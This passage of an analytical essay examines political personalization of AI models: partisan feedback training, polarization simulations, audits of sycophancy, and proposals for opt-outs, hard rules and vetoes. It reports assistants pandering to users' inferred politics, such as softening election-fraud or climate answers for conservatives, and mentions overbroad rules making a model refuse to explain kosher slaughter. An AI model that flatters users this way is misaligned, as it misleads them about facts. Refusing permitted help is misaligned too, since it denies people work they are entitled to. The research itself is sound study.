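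For the second link, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open-weight models on feedback from imaginary voters. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 500 survey questions, and each voter preferred the answer most popular in his party, according to Pew surveys. One copy in each pair learned from a 90 percent Democratic audience and the other from a 90 percent Republican one. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions that sharply divide the parties. On average, the two copies of Mistral-7B gave different answers to 12 percent of these questions, compared with 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 41 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all five runs with each model, the copies' answers differed on average in the same political direction as their feedback.

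The copies of Qwen differed almost as often on subjects the researchers had left out of the training. The other two models showed this less consistently. Still, a congregation that retrains a model on sexual ethics should check whether its answers about welfare or foreign policy have changed too.

These experiments show that partisan feedback can make copies of a model diverge, but there is no evidence yet that this is happening to the models people use. The models were small, the feedback was synthetic, and the audiences were probably far more partisan than those of Grok or Claude. Real users also give feedback on recipes and spreadsheets, which should weaken the effect of political feedback. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3 to 4 percent of the questions. The questions came from opinion surveys, so the copies diverged mainly on values and policy, and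 it remains largely unclear whether they would diverge on facts.

A company can weaken the second link by pooling feedback, so that each of its models learns from all users instead of only its own. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on an even smaller model. With separate feedback, the copies differed on 31.9 percent of questions. This fell to 16.9 percent when half the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8 percent when all of it did. Two copies will differ a little by chance, so 3.8 percent may mean almost no political divergence. They ran each condition only once, but the decline was steady.

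Pooling feedback across companies would be harder, because they have commercial reasons to protect their data and please their existing users. A congregation would also supply only a tiny share of the pooled feedback, so its preferences would again count for little in a weighted average. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to decide whose preferences set the shared target, and when to protect a minority from the majority's preferences.

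### When small differences grow

To find out whether the links reinforce one another, the researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Every user and model has a political position between −1 on the left and 1 on the right. In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own position. A model at position z then moves to

z + η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average feedback from its users. The term with η pulls the model toward its users, and the term with λ pulls it back to the center. In the main version, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

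In a simpler case with two models, whether the models drift apart is sensitive to the assumptions. The models start at −0.05 and 0.05, with half the users at −0.4 and half at 0.4. If the partisan gap in choices is 19.9 points, about 60 percent of the right-hand model's users are on the right, and its users' average position is 0.08. The model moves about 0.0015 toward them and 0.0005 back toward the center, so it drifts outward. If the gap is 10.3 points, its users average only 0.04, and the model drifts back to the center. If people show these gaps only once the models are twice as far apart, the models come back together in both cases.

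In the full simulation, models that started slightly to the left or right of one another usually kept that order as they moved apart. Pooling the feedback, or shuffling it among the models, mostly stopped the drift. But the main version assumes that users are very sensitive to small political differences, near the top of the range that the choice experiment supports. No one has tested whether people would notice the differences that the partisan training produced and choose models based on them. The simulation therefore shows that the spiral is possible, but not that it is likely.

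A congregation that makes its own fork chooses the model's values deliberately, so it doesn't need a spiral. The spiral matters more for people who gradually get a separate model without asking for one.

### One assistant, different answers

A single model trained on pooled feedback can still answer Democrats and Republicans differently. Törnberg and colleagues also trained models on balanced feedback that included each user's party. Mistral then gave the two parties different answers to 19 to 24 percent of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4 percent. These figures are rough because they come from one run per model.

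Larger commercial models can shift much further. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six of them 500 survey questions that divide the parties. Without information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the user said she was asking as a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 percent. With a progressive Democrat as the user, it rose only to between 85 and 93 percent, perhaps because the models already assumed the user wanted a Democratic answer. The cue was unusually blunt, though, and a model could have interpreted it as a request for a conservative's view.

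A label can also lead a model to misjudge a user's opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model which knows only a user's identity has to guess her opinions from a stereotype. A Democrat who opposes abortion, for example, might get an answer designed to please someone who supports abortion rights.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used more natural conversations, in which scripted users revealed their views over several messages, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In the climate columns below, 10 means full agreement with the scientific consensus.

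| Assistant | Abortion answers that took no position | Average climate answer to strong skeptics | Average climate answer to users who strongly accept the science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 6.78 | 8.35 |

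On abortion, GPT-5.5 gave liberals strongly pro-choice answers and gave strong conservatives a compromise position. On climate, four of the six assistants told everyone nearly the same thing. Gemma took a position in only about half of its answers to skeptics, which the averages don't show. Grok usually told skeptics that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, and it sided with them outright in about a quarter of its answers. All six assistants condemned Nazism, even to a sympathizer. All six also adapted to users' tastes in pizza toppings, which suggests that they could have accommodated climate skeptics and that training or rules kept most of them from doing so.

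Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, found a similar pattern when another AI model played users with different politics. After each conversation, they asked ChatGPT whether vaccines do more harm than good, and it said no to nearly every user. They also asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly said no in more than 85 percent of its answers to liberals and centrists, but in only 60 to 70 percent of its answers to the most conservative users. The other answers typically mentioned concerns or allegations before stating that investigators had found no evidence. The researchers consider their estimates an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most real people do.

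The gap was largest where an assistant could soften an answer without saying something obviously false. No user can discover this gap from her own conversations, and the same is true of the grievances that personalization hides.

### Do agreeable assistants change what people believe?

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with users whether or not they are right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example. If you ask a chatbot whether movies are getting longer or it's just you, it will probably agree that they are. It will probably also agree if you ask whether they are getting shorter. Two users can thus come away with opposite beliefs about something either could have looked up.

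Developers partly cause sycophancy by training models on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. An assistant's memory of a user can make it worse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement, though not in every model. It also notes that an assistant can recognize a user's political views and still introduce others.

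The effect on people is less clear than the effect on answers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on topics including investments, charity and public policy. Their chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who consulted it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who did not, probably because even a sycophantic chatbot mentions things people hadn't considered. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had predicted the opposite. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than those who used no chatbot.

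These were single conversations, mostly about the kinds of decisions economists study, so they can't show how a year with a personalized assistant affects someone's politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* tested political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while models deliberately made sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did. So there is only weak evidence that ordinary sycophancy already polarizes people.

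Chatbots can also reduce polarization by breaking partisan stereotypes. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found this effect in conversations with chatbots that, for example, played a fellow Democrat who disagreed with the user.

Knowing that an assistant flatters people only partly protects users. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, modeled an adviser that values both accuracy and pleasing the user. Users who understand this can discount the political slant, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Others mistake the slant for information.

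### The risks of one answer for everyone

A shared default can mislead people too. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which people discussed obscure political topics with a model, unaware that researchers had given some versions a liberal or conservative bias. A few exchanges with a biased version shifted their opinions. If everyone used the same biased model, it could shift the whole public's opinions in the same direction, and nobody would have a different assistant to compare it with.

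A shared default's ordinary errors would also reach everyone. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes a study in which people checked headlines with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it.

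If three assistants each get one factual question in 20 wrong, independently of one another, all three will be wrong on the same question only once in 8,000. They will disagree on about 14 percent of questions, so anyone who compares them can spot a possible error, which isn't possible with a single assistant. Real models make many of the same mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text, and most people in the choice experiment went back to the model they already liked. Journalists and researchers can still compare separate models.

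Uniformity also gives a lot of power to whoever sets the default. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, compares this with the licensing of printing presses in England, which gave a London guild a near-monopoly for almost two centuries. She wants governments, doctors and community groups to tune their own models. Timoneda's results show how a company could use such power. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. If refusals count as neutral, the average answer barely changed, so a simple test for bias would have missed the shift.

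People may also reject good information from a shared assistant they consider hostile. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct economic misconceptions when people believed it was politically biased. Many conservatives have some reason for suspicion, because in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the default answers of every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. A conservative might accept the same correction more readily from an assistant she had chosen.

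In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientist Andrew Hall sees the appeal of separate models, since people would feel less coerced. But he worries that the models would tell people only what they already believe. An experiment by Hall and his colleagues suggests that this problem is avoidable.

### What can differ without dividing the facts

The study's participants used two versions of the fact-checking chatbot, one drawing on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. When people could choose, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Yet both versions gave correct verdicts on most headlines, and these verdicts were mostly effective whichever version gave them. The researchers had told both versions to cite independent fact-checkers where possible. People can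 have assistants with different politics and still learn many of the same facts, provided the assistants share some reliable sources.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends that AI systems be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful opinions. It makes sense to expect accuracy from a church's own chatbot, but not neutrality, because the chatbot exists to teach the church's views. Its tone, values and choice of examples can differ from those of other assistants without depriving outsiders of a fact they need.

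Many facts are uncertain, so an accurate assistant also needs the right level of confidence. It can explain climate change to a farmer through harvests and to a banker through insurance losses, but its estimate of the likelihood that humans cause the warming should not depend on who asks or how they vote. A shared estimate can still be wrong. In early 2020, American health officials advised the public against wearing masks, then reversed themselves in April. An assistant that only repeated official advice would have made the same reversal. Users would have been better prepared for the change if the assistant had given its reasons and doubts.

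ChatGPT's softer answers about the 2020 election are a borderline case. The statement "there is no credible evidence of widespread fraud" is true, but someone who already suspects fraud may hear it as an admission that there was some. A better answer would say no first, to everyone, and then address the user's worry. Sarah Cen, who worked on a large study of chatbots' election answers, similarly suggested to Fortune (2025) that an assistant could begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows.

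Emphasis is harder to police. Suppose there are ten well-established findings about immigration, and two assistants each mention the four that best suit their users. Both would pass a fact-check, yet their users may hear none of the same findings. Requiring every assistant to mention all ten would make answers tedious, and someone would have to choose the ten. A more modest remedy is for an assistant to mention the strongest finding against the user's view whenever she asks about a public decision.

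Religious claims about the physical world are a harder case. A congregation may believe that the earth is about 6,000 years old and want its assistant to teach this to children. The assistant can say that the church teaches this and that geologists put the earth's age at about 4.5 billion years. The children then learn their parents' belief and also what their neighbors know. Some parents would reject even that answer. Outsiders would lose little if the assistant taught only the church's view, because few public decisions depend on the age of the earth. They would lose much more if it told its users that measles isn't contagious or that the losing candidate had won an election.

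## Who decides where opting out ends, and what veto remains?

Someone has to decide, for example, that a church's chatbot may teach a young earth but may not tell parents that measles isn't contagious. The church can't settle this by leaving the shared assistant, because the question is what it may do once it has left. A congregation with its own assistant has little reason to fight secular users over the shared default on marriage, but it still has to argue with them about which rules a group may opt out of and which bind everyone.

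Fights over the boundary should be rarer than fights over defaults, but they can be fiercer. In the loss model, when the default is at 3, a congregation at 9 can leave and lose only 4. If the developer turns that default into a hard rule, the congregation can't leave and loses 36, an increase of 32. The change in the default from 5 to 3 increased the congregation's loss by only 20, even when it had no exit.

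With a fork, the congregation can ignore OpenAI's hard rules, but it still has to obey the law, and its neighbors can ask legislators for more laws. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker and the couple can each say that the matter concerns their own lives. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker in a similar case because state officials had shown hostility to his religion, but it left open whether bakers may generally refuse on religious grounds.

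### Companies draw the boundary for now

AI companies currently decide which of their own rules users may opt out of. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it preferred to make as many rules as possible guidelines, which a mere cue can override, to avoid being paternalistic. That preference favors a narrow set of hard rules. But the goals in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, so OpenAI could make a rule hard because breaking it would embarrass the company, even if it would hurt nobody else.

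Consultation has changed this only a little. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI turned the participants' rankings into proposed rules, and internal reviewers weighed these against safety policy, changes already under way and practical limits. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledged this and conceded that a process with so many automated steps might not be legitimate enough.

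A company is well placed to make the first decision because it can see how people misuse its models and can change a rule within days. But it answers to its customers, its investors and the law, and a small group burdened by a hard rule may have no influence over any of them.

### Proposals for sharing the decision

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, want personalization within limits. They object that developers have typically tuned models on feedback from fewer than 100 people, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They also worry about racist or extremist assistants, so they propose three tiers of control. The law sets the outer limits and forbids, for example, personalizing a model to incite genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits. One might allow far-right and far-left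 assistants, while another allows only centrist ones. Users control the rest, such as reading level and style.

This makes clear whose rule wins in a conflict, but it leaves most of the disputed cases to companies, which may decide them based on ethics, strategy or profit. Kirk and colleagues leave open who should decide, and they expect philosophers to draw the boundary differently. Mill might allow any personalization that harms nobody else, while Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might ask whether it undermines the common good. Mill could therefore accept an assistant that encourages believers to avoid unbelievers, even if the other two would not.

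In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) would instead spread authority among many bodies, each governing its own domain. The developer of a base model would keep the fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities would fork the model and decide the rest, and other groups could fork those forks. In their 2025 paper, the centers of authority include users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The researchers doubt that discussion will ever bring everyone to the same values, so they want institutions that help people live with disagreement.

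A congregation knows its own norms better than OpenAI does, and that is a strong reason to let it govern them. But overlapping bodies can claim authority over the same rule. Parents, the school, the app's developer and the education ministry may each think they should decide whether a school's chatbot discusses sexuality with pupils. Leibo and colleagues rely on courts, legislatures and negotiation to handle such conflicts. They accept that these institutions can keep the peace through coercion or habit, so a minority may have stopped complaining only because it has given up.

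Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is hard to draw. In one example, an extremist social network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They don't say whether the base model's developer should prevent this, because doing so might itself be an abuse of power. They suggest involving niche communities in writing the policy, and they expect people to grapple with the problem for a long time. They also point out that a society can tolerate one odd person's assistant much more easily than a subgroup that larger groups consider unacceptable. A congregation's fork may therefore meet more opposition than the same instructions in one believer's settings.

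Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish safety from the attempt to make AI help people flourish. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper gives their personal views. They think safety can arguably survive some central control, but that any central definition of the good life will end in paternalism or authoritarianism. They therefore want public constitutions for AI models, with numbered versions that show what has changed and modules that communities can write themselves. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling module from an educational charity. Groups would be free to "fork and exit", so none would need to impose its values on a shared model.

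Numbered versions would help a congregation notice that a default had become a hard rule, but the congregation would still need some power to object. The proposal also depends on a narrow idea of safety. Laukkonen and colleagues compiled a list of safety topics from company frameworks and draft regulations, and it runs from biological weapons to "exclusionary outputs". If a church ordains only men, its chatbot's explanation of this might count as exclusionary. If safety covers that much, central control extends to many of the questions the proposal would leave to communities.

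### Four questions for sorting rules

All of these proposals need a way to decide which side of the boundary a rule belongs on. Four questions help:

1. Who bears the effect?
2. Can they refuse it?
3. Can it be undone?
4. Is one exception enough to cause it?

Users should be free to opt out of a rule if they bear the effects themselves and can refuse them, however much other people disapprove. If outsiders bear the effects and can't refuse them, the case for a hard rule is strong when the harm is permanent or a single exception can cause it. When the harm to outsiders builds up slowly and is reversible, a label, damages or a limit on scale may be enough.

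| Rule | Who bears the effect? | Can they refuse it? | Can it be undone? | Is one exception enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | The user | Yes | Yes | No | Leave it to the user |
| Religious etiquette | Members of the group | Mostly | Yes | No | Leave it to the group |
| Explicit fiction for adults | The user, and any child who gets access | Adults can, children often can't | Not always | For one child, yes | Let adults opt in, with an age check |
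| Mass political persuasion | Voters and everyone they help govern | Only partly | Not before the next election | In a close election | Unclear |
| Images of real people | The person pictured | No | Rarely, once people share them | Yes | Hard rule for sexual images without consent, unclear for satire |
| Weapons help | Potentially anyone | No | No | Yes | Hard rule |

A group's claim over AI defaults stops at its own assistant, as religious etiquette shows. Many Muslims consider pictures of Muhammad forbidden, and a mosque can reasonably want its own assistant to refuse to draw them. If it asks for every assistant to refuse, it is trying to bind people who don't share the belief, over pictures its members may never see.

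Whether to allow explicit fiction depends mostly on how well a developer can check ages. A poor check lets children read it, but under a strict one adults have to hand over identity documents even to read a love scene.

The test gives the wrong answer for satire. A politician can't refuse an unflattering AI cartoon or erase it from the internet, and one cartoon is enough to mock him. A developer who relied on these questions alone would forbid it, yet democracies protect such cartoons for good reason. The questions cover how far an effect reaches but not whether the person has a right to be spared it. A president has no such right when the effect is ridicule, although a woman does have a right not to appear in a stranger's pornography.

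Mass persuasion is a harder case still. Suppose a campaign sends personalized messages to a million voters and one in 1,000 switches sides. Those 1,000 switches move the margin by 2,000 votes, because each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. One exempt campaign could therefore decide a close election, though it would not change the result of most elections.

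Whether this is a harm depends on how the campaign persuades people. Campaigns have long sent different letters to farmers and pensioners, and a voter who changes her mind because of a true argument hasn't been harmed. Lies, fake identities and messages that exploit a model's information about someone's fears are clearer targets for a hard rule. Even then, a developer that sees a request for one letter can't easily tell whether it is the first of a million.

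### A veto over hard rules that leave no way out

Suppose a developer adds a hard rule against helping anyone hurt animals, and its model then refuses to explain kosher or halal slaughter. Jews and Muslims who need that help can't turn the rule off, and the other large developers may have the same rule. If they do, leaving doesn't reduce these users' loss, so the freedom to leave is no reason to deny them a veto. They also have reason to doubt that a majority will protect them. Flanders banned slaughter without stunning, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted the ban in 2020, as did the European Court of Human Rights in 2024.

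A full veto would nevertheless be dangerous. If 15 groups, roughly the number Anthropic has consulted, each had a veto and an independent 10 percent chance of blocking any given hard rule, the chance that at least one would block it is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

A group could block a rule against helping with nerve agents in order to win an unrelated concession, just as Hungary blocked the loan to Ukraine. If at least three groups had to object, the chance of a block would drop to about 18 percent. But Jews and Muslims would be only two groups, so the threshold would remove the protection in the case that justified having it.

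A safer veto would let a burdened group block a rule only for its own members. Holdouts would then have little to bargain with. If Hungary's veto could only have exempted Hungary, Viktor Orbán would have had nothing to trade. This limit also avoids the question of who speaks for all Muslims or all Catholics, because a group would decide only for people who had joined it.

Even this narrow veto is too strong for rules where one exception is enough to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A group that objects to a rule on weapons should instead get a hearing and, where possible, narrower wording. Britain restricts carrying blades in public but allows a defense for religious reasons, which protects Sikhs who carry a kirpan, a ceremonial blade. Similarly, a rule on weapons could allow a model to help a Sikh choose a kirpan while still forbidding it to help anyone make a bomb.

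Somebody also has to judge whether a burden is real. If the developer does, it would be ruling on a complaint against itself. An outside panel would be fairer, provided it had a deadline, because a group that can delay a safety rule indefinitely has a full veto in practice.

### A veto over closing an exit

A group that gives up its say over a shared default in exchange for an opt-out is left with neither if the developer later ends the opt-out, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o. A religious school, for example, may by then have trained its teachers and written its lessons around its exemption. A veto over the withdrawal would protect the exemption it was promised.

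However, old options are expensive to maintain and can have security flaws. A developer that could never withdraw one would offer fewer of them, which would hurt the next group that asked for one. The group could also exploit the developer's costs. If an old default costs the developer $100,000 a year to keep and is worth $20,000 a year to the group, the group could demand almost $100,000 a year to let the developer withdraw it.

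In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways of protecting an entitlement. A property rule forbids anyone from taking it without the holder's consent, while a liability rule allows this if the taker pays compensation set by a third party. Under a liability rule, the developer could end the opt-out by paying the group $20,000 a year, so the group would lose nothing but could not demand more.

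The price is hard to set because an outsider can estimate what a school spent on training, but has no good way to value religious counsel that a believer trusts. Replacement in kind would usually be better. The developer could carry the group's instructions over to a newer model and keep the old one until the group had tested the result, or publish the old model's parameters if that were safe. The developer should be able to suspend an option at once for a serious security flaw, but an outsider should review the decision afterward so that the developer can't use a false emergency to suspend an option it finds inconvenient.

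This veto is easier to justify than one over hard rules because the developer can limit its own exposure by choosing which exits to promise and for how long. A group that wants ten years of protection can negotiate for it before giving up its other demands.

### Stretching "safety" and "private choice"

A developer could defeat all of this by presenting its own preferences as safety, and governments can do the same on a larger scale. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values", which leaves little room to opt out of anything political. The problem is milder in the United States, but the newest American models already override many users on some low-stakes matters.

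Anyone who wants a hard rule should therefore have to name the people it protects and explain how they would get hurt. "Users would be better off" is usually too weak a reason, because users can judge that for themselves. One exception is a user who is thinking about suicide. She would bear the harm herself, but she may be in no state to refuse it, and death can't be undone.

People who write safety rules in good faith can still build their own preferences into them. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can't reliably tell which of their own moral rules other cultures would accept. An engineer in San Francisco, for example, may sincerely consider it unsafe to tell a wife that her marriage vows still bind her. Reviewers from outside the company's culture would be more likely to notice that this judgment rests on a disputed view of marriage.

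A group can also stretch "private choice" to cover harm. Kirk and colleagues imagine a user who privately adapts a model to write misogynistic comments, then posts them on forums where others can read them. Leibo and colleagues sensibly suggest that once a personalized assistant deals with other people, those people's shared norms apply, whatever its owner has programmed.

That line misses harm that begins in a private conversation. Leibo and colleagues retell the case of a man accused of violence who had apparently become radicalized within six months of trading racist memes with a friend, at first as a joke. They point out that the friend could have been a chatbot that reflected his jokes back at him, and they want companion chatbots to push back lightly when users say such things. That seems proportionate, since a ban on offensive jokes in private would restrict many people who will never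 hurt anyone.

A group's choice may also not be every member's choice. If a church's chatbot told a child to keep quiet about abuse by a relative, the child would be harmed without having chosen the chatbot or being able to leave the church. Every assistant that children use should tell them where to get help, and no parent, school or congregation should be able to switch that off.

### What makes a way out count

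A developer that refuses a veto because people can leave should have to show that they really can. Five conditions matter:

1. People know about the way out. The developer should tell them before they need it.
2. They can afford it in money, time and effort. Kirk and colleagues warn that minorities may need to change more of a model's defaults than other users, so they may have to do more of the work. Leaving can also have social costs. A member who dislikes her church's chatbot can install another in a minute, but if the church expects everyone to use its own, she may risk losing friends.
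3. It is adequate, meaning that it gives the group what it wanted and doesn't merely change the answers.
4. It is portable. A group should be able to take its instructions, examples and history to another provider in a form that works there. A guide in plain language passes this test more easily than settings that only one company's software can read.
5. It is durable. The developer should promise a minimum term, notice before any change, and a replacement if it closes the exit.

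Adequacy is the easiest of these to fake. A developer can demonstrate a Catholic setting by showing that the model's answers change, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can respond to a label by exaggerating a stereotype. They would compare its answers with what members of the group actually say, before and after the setting is on:

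gain = D(default, group) − D(adjusted, group)

D measures how far the model's answers are from the group's. Suppose a parish of eighty people divides 70, 20 and 10 percent among three answers to a moral question, while the default model gives those answers 20, 70 and 10 percent of the time. A common measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is 50 points. With the Catholic setting on, the model gives the three answers 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time, so the distance falls to 10 points, a gain of 40.

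The model now never gives the answer that eight of the parishioners hold. The developer could truthfully report that the setting had removed four-fifths of the mismatch, but those eight people would still need a way to opt out of the parish's version. An outside auditor should therefore check for missing views as well as the average, and ask the parishioners whether the answers sound like their faith.
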